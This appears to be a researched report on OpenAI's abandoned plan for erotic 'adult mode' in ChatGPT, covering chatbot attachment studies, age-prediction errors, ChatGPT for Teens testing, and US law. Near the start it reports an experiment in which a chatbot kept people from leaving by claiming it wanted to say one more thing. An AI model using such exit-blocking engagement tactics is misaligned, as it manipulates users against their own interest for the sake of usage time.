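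The researchers then tried the same tactics on 1,161 people who had just chatted with an AI for 15 minutes. When the chatbot simply said goodbye, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity or annoyance, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra time.

Another 80 seconds in an app is not a serious harm, and the researchers did not test ChatGPT or Copilot. But the experiment shows that a company can't assume people are enjoying a chatbot just because they keep using it. Altman's denial of "usage-maxxing" would be easier to assess if OpenAI published figures on what happens when ChatGPT users try to leave.

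### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

Emotional use of ChatGPT is concentrated in a small group. Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for signs such as loneliness, affection and dependence in more than three million conversations. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most people rarely or never showed most of these signs. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

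OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated what share of users showed signs of serious trouble in a given week. The right-hand column applies those shares to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had around then.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
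| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

For the second row, 0.15 percent of 800 million people is 1.2 million. OpenAI could therefore truthfully call these conversations extremely rare, even though more than a million people a week were having them.

The rows shouldn't be added together, because some users show more than one sign. OpenAI also says it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. With this many users, even a detector that wrongly flagged only one in 2,000 as suicidal would produce about 400,000 false cases.

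The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Many people become suicidal or psychotic for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and some of them then talk to ChatGPT because they are in trouble. To establish cause, researchers would need to compare users with similar non-users, or follow the same people from before they started using it. Emotional attachment to ChatGPT can't occur without ChatGPT, but people who become attached may already have been isolated.

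At a rate of 0.07 percent, a trial with 2,028 participants would include only one or two people with signs of psychosis or mania. Researchers could therefore find no harm on average and still miss rare cases like the death of Adam Raine, whose parents blame ChatGPT.

### What is known about erotic and romantic use

There is little evidence on erotica alone. *Erotic AI Chatbots Offer Research Opportunities for the Behavioral Sciences*, a 2025 paper, concluded that there was no reliable account of how or why people sext with AI, or whether it harms or helps them. Researchers have since learned a little more, mostly about romance.

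The share of users who have romantic relationships with chatbots depends heavily on the app. About half of Replika users report one, according to *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review. When Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users to describe their relationship with chatbots in their own words, only 3 to 4 percent described a romantic or intimate partner. Neither figure counts sexual conversations, which a romantic relationship with a chatbot may not include. Among the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial, 33 percent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, a much broader category than romance.

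None of the trials above separates the effects of sexual content from those of companionship. Kirk and colleagues assigned people to emotional or political topics, and Fang and colleagues to personal, non-personal or open-ended ones. In De Freitas's week-long study, the software replaced explicit messages before they reached the chatbot, so that OpenAI would not ban the researchers' account. A proper test would vary the two independently. Some people would get explicit stories with no continuing character, some a continuing companion that never turned sexual, some both and some neither.

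Users often mix erotic and companion use. The 2025 paper on erotic chatbots quotes a Reddit user who set out to have a sexual role-play and ended up with "a very touching platonic story". When Replika removed erotic role-play, some users reacted with something like grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues. *Measuring Love Toward AI* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that people mainly want practical, passionate or companionable love from an AI and have little interest in a casual fling. This supports Jessica Ji's view that erotica belongs with other kinds of emotional engagement, at least for users who want a partner, but it is weaker evidence about users such as a novelist who wants help with one scene.

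Users say they like shaping sexual content to their exact tastes and exploring things they would be afraid to bring up with another person. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) reports that people who feel hooked on sexual chatbots give much the same reasons for using them. Their accounts show that compulsive sexual use exists, but not how common it is.

*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman and Andreou, 2026) studied Character.AI and what its users post on Reddit. Some users complained that their chatbots were too sexual, and others complained that they weren't sexual enough. An opt-in setting like the one Altman described could in principle help both groups.

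### How the two men's factual claims hold up

Altman is probably right that most adults can talk to a friendly chatbot without serious harm, at least for a few weeks. But none of these trials tested erotica, so they don't establish that it is safe.

Some evidence about ChatGPT's answers supports Altman's claim that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, but OpenAI has not shown that users themselves were doing any better. It estimated that its latest update had made responses that fell short of its standards 65 percent less common in conversations about severe mental illness, and about 80 percent less common in those about emotional reliance. Clinicians also found 42 percent fewer undesirable answers on emotional reliance from the new model than from GPT-4o. The comparison is awkward for Altman because he had promised to bring back much of what people liked about GPT-4o.

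The evidence gives less support to Altman's idea that OpenAI can protect a distinct group of people in crisis and relax the rules for everyone else. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment grew in a sample chosen to represent British adults, most of whom would never trigger a crisis warning.

Suleyman's strongest factual claim is that people will see a mind in an AI that behaves like a person. In the same trial, participants who used a warm AI for a month rated AI 11 points higher on seeming conscious than those who used a cold one, and about 5 points higher on actually being conscious, though most still believed it was not conscious. A single conversation did not significantly change whether people thought AI was actually conscious, so the belief seems to build with repeated use.

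Suleyman may have overestimated how much memory matters. An AI that remembered past conversations seemed somewhat more conscious to users, but memory had little effect on how attached they became.

Suleyman's claim that sexbots and erotica are "very dangerous" goes beyond the evidence. Erotic companions may prove that dangerous, but the documented risk comes from warmth, and Microsoft has been making Copilot warmer. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people became most attached to a moderately warm AI rather than to the warmest version.

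## What became of OpenAI's plan, and what limits apply now?

OpenAI never released adult mode. It missed Altman's December 2025 date and a second date in early 2026, then shelved the plan indefinitely in March. As of September 2026, ChatGPT still did not provide graphic erotica to any users, including adults.

### Two delays and an objection

OpenAI first moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). By March it had also decided that "erotica" would mean explicit text conversations for adults, and that ChatGPT would not produce explicit images, audio or video. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson described this as smut rather than pornography.

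Those exclusions ruled out anything like Grok's Ani, who has a face and a voice. They did little to limit emotional attachment, since people can carry on a romance entirely in text.

In January OpenAI briefed its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, the eight advisers it had introduced on the day of Altman's October post, and they objected unanimously. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, they argued that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would inevitably find a way in. One member, pointing to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Keegan writes in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* that the members were "furious".

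OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead. A better age gate would have addressed the worry about minors, but not the worry about dependence, which applies to adults too.

Some employees shared these concerns and warned of compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material, and users giving up real relationships. Altman had not told his staff about the October post in advance. The Journal also reported that he had suggested erotic content would boost growth and revenue. This is hard to reconcile with his interview that August, in which he gave a "sexbot avatar" as his example of growth OpenAI had passed up.

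At the start of March, OpenAI delayed the launch again, saying it wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users". The Decoder calls this delay indefinite, but also notes that OpenAI insisted adult mode was still coming. A more significant change followed three weeks later.

### Why OpenAI shelved it

The Financial Times reported on 25 March 2026 that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. Many other outlets covered the story on the 26th, so both dates circulate. OpenAI confirmed the decision to the Financial Times, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

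OpenAI's own explanation was that it first wanted to study how explicit chats and emotional attachment affect people over the long term, and would decide about the product afterwards. The other explanations come mostly from unnamed people who spoke to the press:

- **Investors** doubted that the product was worth the damage to OpenAI's reputation. Two people told the Financial Times that some investors saw "relatively small upside".
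- **Staff** questioned whether erotica served OpenAI's mission. heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* repeats a quote from someone who reportedly left over the plan and who said, "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family".
- **Engineers** had trouble with the training. OpenAI had taught its models to avoid sexual content, and when it trained them on datasets that included some, they also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out.
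- **Management** was cutting side projects. That same week OpenAI announced the end of Sora, its video generator, and investors wanted it to concentrate on a "super app" for business that would combine ChatGPT with coding tools.

OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits, including the Raine case, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it had just told investors that these lawsuits were among the main risks to its business.

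The advisers' objection can't have been enough by itself to end the plan, because OpenAI carried on for two months after hearing it. The training problems and age-prediction errors were serious, but OpenAI could have kept working on them if it had badly wanted the product. Investor pressure and the retreat to core products fit the timing best. According to heise, investors' criticism and internal resistance were decisive, though that account relies on anonymous sources.

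OpenAI's stated reason could still be true. The research it called for was missing, since no published trial had separated the effects of erotica from those of companionship. But that research was also missing in October 2025, when Altman said the company could safely relax its restrictions. OpenAI asked for research on attachment as well as explicit chats, and so accepted that the two might be connected. Jessica Ji had argued this, and Altman had largely ignored it when he defended adult freedom.

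### The two errors in age prediction

OpenAI's age-prediction model estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and the age they give, neither of which proves how old they are. It may classify a 16-year-old who asks about tax law at midnight as an adult, or a 30-year-old teacher who asks about algebra homework every afternoon as a teenager.

The model can therefore mistake a minor for an adult, which would expose a child to adult content, or mistake an adult for a minor, which takes away features the adult is entitled to. Adults who notice the mistake can correct it with a selfie or an ID, but a teenager given an adult's version of ChatGPT has little reason to report it.

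The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system had at one point classed about 12 percent of minors as adults, and that about 100 million under-18s were using ChatGPT each week. At that rate, the system would have classed about 12 million of them as adults.

The figure of 12 million assumes that the 12 percent is a share of minors and that it holds for all 100 million of them, although the sample OpenAI tested may have been different. It also assumes that the rate is current, but "at one point" suggests that it may have improved. The figure counts every minor whom the software would have let through, whether or not they would have looked for erotica.

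The biggest assumption is that age prediction would have been the only barrier. Altman had promised erotica only for "verified adults", but The Next Web reports that OpenAI's approach relied on prediction rather than hard identity checks. Requiring an ID from everyone who switched on adult mode would have stopped most of the 12 million, though some might have borrowed a parent's.

OpenAI could also have made the software stricter. Suppose the model estimates each user's probability of being under 18, and OpenAI treats anyone above 50 percent as a minor. Lowering the cut-off to 20 percent would catch more teenagers who behave like adults, but it would also misclassify more adults as minors. Adults greatly outnumber minors on ChatGPT, so even a small rise in the error rate for adults would affect many people. The table uses 800 million weekly users, 100 million of them minors. Its error rates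 are invented, except for the 12 percent.

| | Looser cut-off | Stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Minors classed as adults | 12% (12 million) | 6% (6 million) |
| Adults classed as minors | 2% (14 million) | 8% (56 million) |

In this example, OpenAI wrongly restricts 42 million more adults to protect 6 million more minors. That may well be worthwhile, since an adult can fix the error in a few minutes, though only by submitting a face scan or an ID.

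The Financial Times gave a slightly different error rate, more than 10 percent. The Next Web took this to mean that about one in ten users of all ages could be misclassified. An overall error rate is a poor measure of child safety, because software that classified everyone as an adult would miss every minor and still, with the user numbers above, be wrong only 12.5 percent of the time.

OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. Both claims may be true, and they are reasons to expect errors from any company that tries this and to ask for proof of age before showing anyone explicit material.

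### What ChatGPT allows adults now

OpenAI shelved the launch, so the old restrictions stayed in place. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for a model update released on 6 August, describes an extra safeguard outside the model that is meant to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users. It applies to everyone, with further limits for users who may be under 18. OpenAI mentions the safeguard just after reporting that the larger of its two new models did worse than its predecessor in tests on disallowed sexual content, which means it was apparently somewhat more likely to write such material.

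A month later, OpenAI still had not set a launch date or cancelled the idea, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an opinion article in a Brazilian newspaper.

In the meantime, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, stated that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. This rule offers some protection to adults who become dependent without being in crisis, whom Altman's 2025 exceptions left out. But it only sets out what the model should do, and the card's results for emotional reliance among minors can't show how well the rule works for adults.

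ChatGPT and Copilot now have much the same limits on erotica, but they still differ on romance. OpenAI trains its models to refuse romantic role-play with minors, while the limits Microsoft announced for Copilot in October 2025 ruled out romance and flirting for adults too.

### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that ChatGPT moves people into it automatically if they give an age in that range or if ChatGPT estimates that they are under 18. ChatGPT for Teens blocks romantic and sexual role-play, reminds teenagers to take breaks, and has a study mode that guides them through homework instead of giving the answers.

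The rules also bar ChatGPT from engaging in romantic talk with teenagers, fostering emotional dependence in them, or suggesting to them that it is conscious or has feelings. In *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026), Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, said the company had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to "develop a relationship to" the chatbot. Suleyman had asked for much the same restraint in his essay a year earlier, but for users of all ages.

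Seven weeks after the launch, Common Sense Media, an American group that studies and campaigns on children's use of technology, rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by the group's Youth AI Safety Institute, is based on more than 4,000 prompts. The testers ran a set of prompts in July and early August, then repeated them on the same kinds of accounts after the launch to see what the new mode had changed.

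The limits on sexual content worked best, and ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play. The limits on friendship worked less well, as ChatGPT still talked like a friend when testers treated it like a person. It also failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but the parents received no alerts. Parents received alerts only for accounts that already had weeks of such conversations.

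The result most relevant to adult mode concerns teenagers who lie about their age. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version over many days, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. This doesn't measure how often the system misses real teenagers, because testers working through a list of prompts may not use ChatGPT the way a 13-year-old does. But a user's statement that they are 13 is about the clearest evidence of age the system will get without an ID.

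Fowler (2026), a member of the testing team, argues in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that OpenAI should limit ChatGPT to adults until it fixes these problems. OpenAI would then rely even more on age detection, which failed with the adult-registered accounts. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that the new version wasn't acting very differently from the old one and that parents would have no way of noticing.

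OpenAI's own test results look much better. In the Astra system card, the new model beat GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories for under-18s, which include sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. The biggest gains were in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

The two sets of results can both be right. OpenAI ran its tests with the under-18 protections switched on, so they measure how the model responds to users already identified as minors, not how well it identifies them. They also show that Astra does better than its predecessor on hard cases, but it could still fail too often. Tests of the model's answers also don't cover parental alerts, which depend on other software.

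### What other companies allow

Companies differ more over companions than over erotica, and some have changed course since Altman's post. In late October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. In January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls. Both companies were restricting minors' relationships with AI characters, while OpenAI has tried to keep teenagers on ChatGPT and change how it talks to them.

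At the start of 2026, Google's guidelines for Gemini and Anthropic's usage policy for Claude both ruled out sexually explicit content, for adults as well as minors. xAI remained the exception among the large developers, with flirtatious companions and looser rules on sexual material, though that January it restricted Grok's editing of pictures of real people after users had made sexualised images of women and children without their consent. An adult user's freedom to choose does not justify such images, because they harm the people pictured.

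### The law

American law has so far concentrated on minors and on honesty about what a chatbot is. The main measures are these:

| Measure | Sexual content | Emotional design | Minors' access | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Limits for known minors | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI; break reminders for known minors | No ban | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's AI companion law | No limits | Regular reminders that the user is not talking to a person | No ban | In force since 5 November 2025 |
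| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | No limits | No limits | No limits | Opened September 2025 |
| GUARD Act | Penalties for chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors | Regular disclosure that the chatbot is not human | Ban on AI companions for minors; age verification | Proposed October 2025 |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, the day before Altman's post. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which plausibly includes ChatGPT. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If they know a user is a minor, they must tell that user at least every three hours to take a break and remind them that the chatbot is not human. They must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. People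 harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

SB 243 would not have stopped adult mode, which was for adults and contained no images. The law's protections for children depend on whether the operator knows that a user is a child, so a teenager whom the software mistakes for an adult may get none of them. But if a user has told ChatGPT that they are 13, a court might well decide that OpenAI knew.

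The Federal Trade Commission sent its inquiry to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and xAI, but not Microsoft. The agency used its power to demand information for a study, so the inquiry itself imposes no restrictions, though it could lead to enforcement.

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced two weeks after Altman's post, goes much further. As introduced, it would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors and require chatbot operators to verify every user's age by more than a typed-in birth date. This would directly address the 12 percent problem, but hundreds of millions of adults would have to prove their age before using a chatbot, even for ordinary tasks such as getting help with a spreadsheet.

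If OpenAI revived adult mode, it would also have to deal with state laws on pornography. The Next Web notes that several states have passed or proposed laws requiring platforms to verify users' ages before showing adult material. Each law's definition of such material determines whether it covers text written by a chatbot. Where a law does cover it, a software estimate of a user's age might not be enough to comply.
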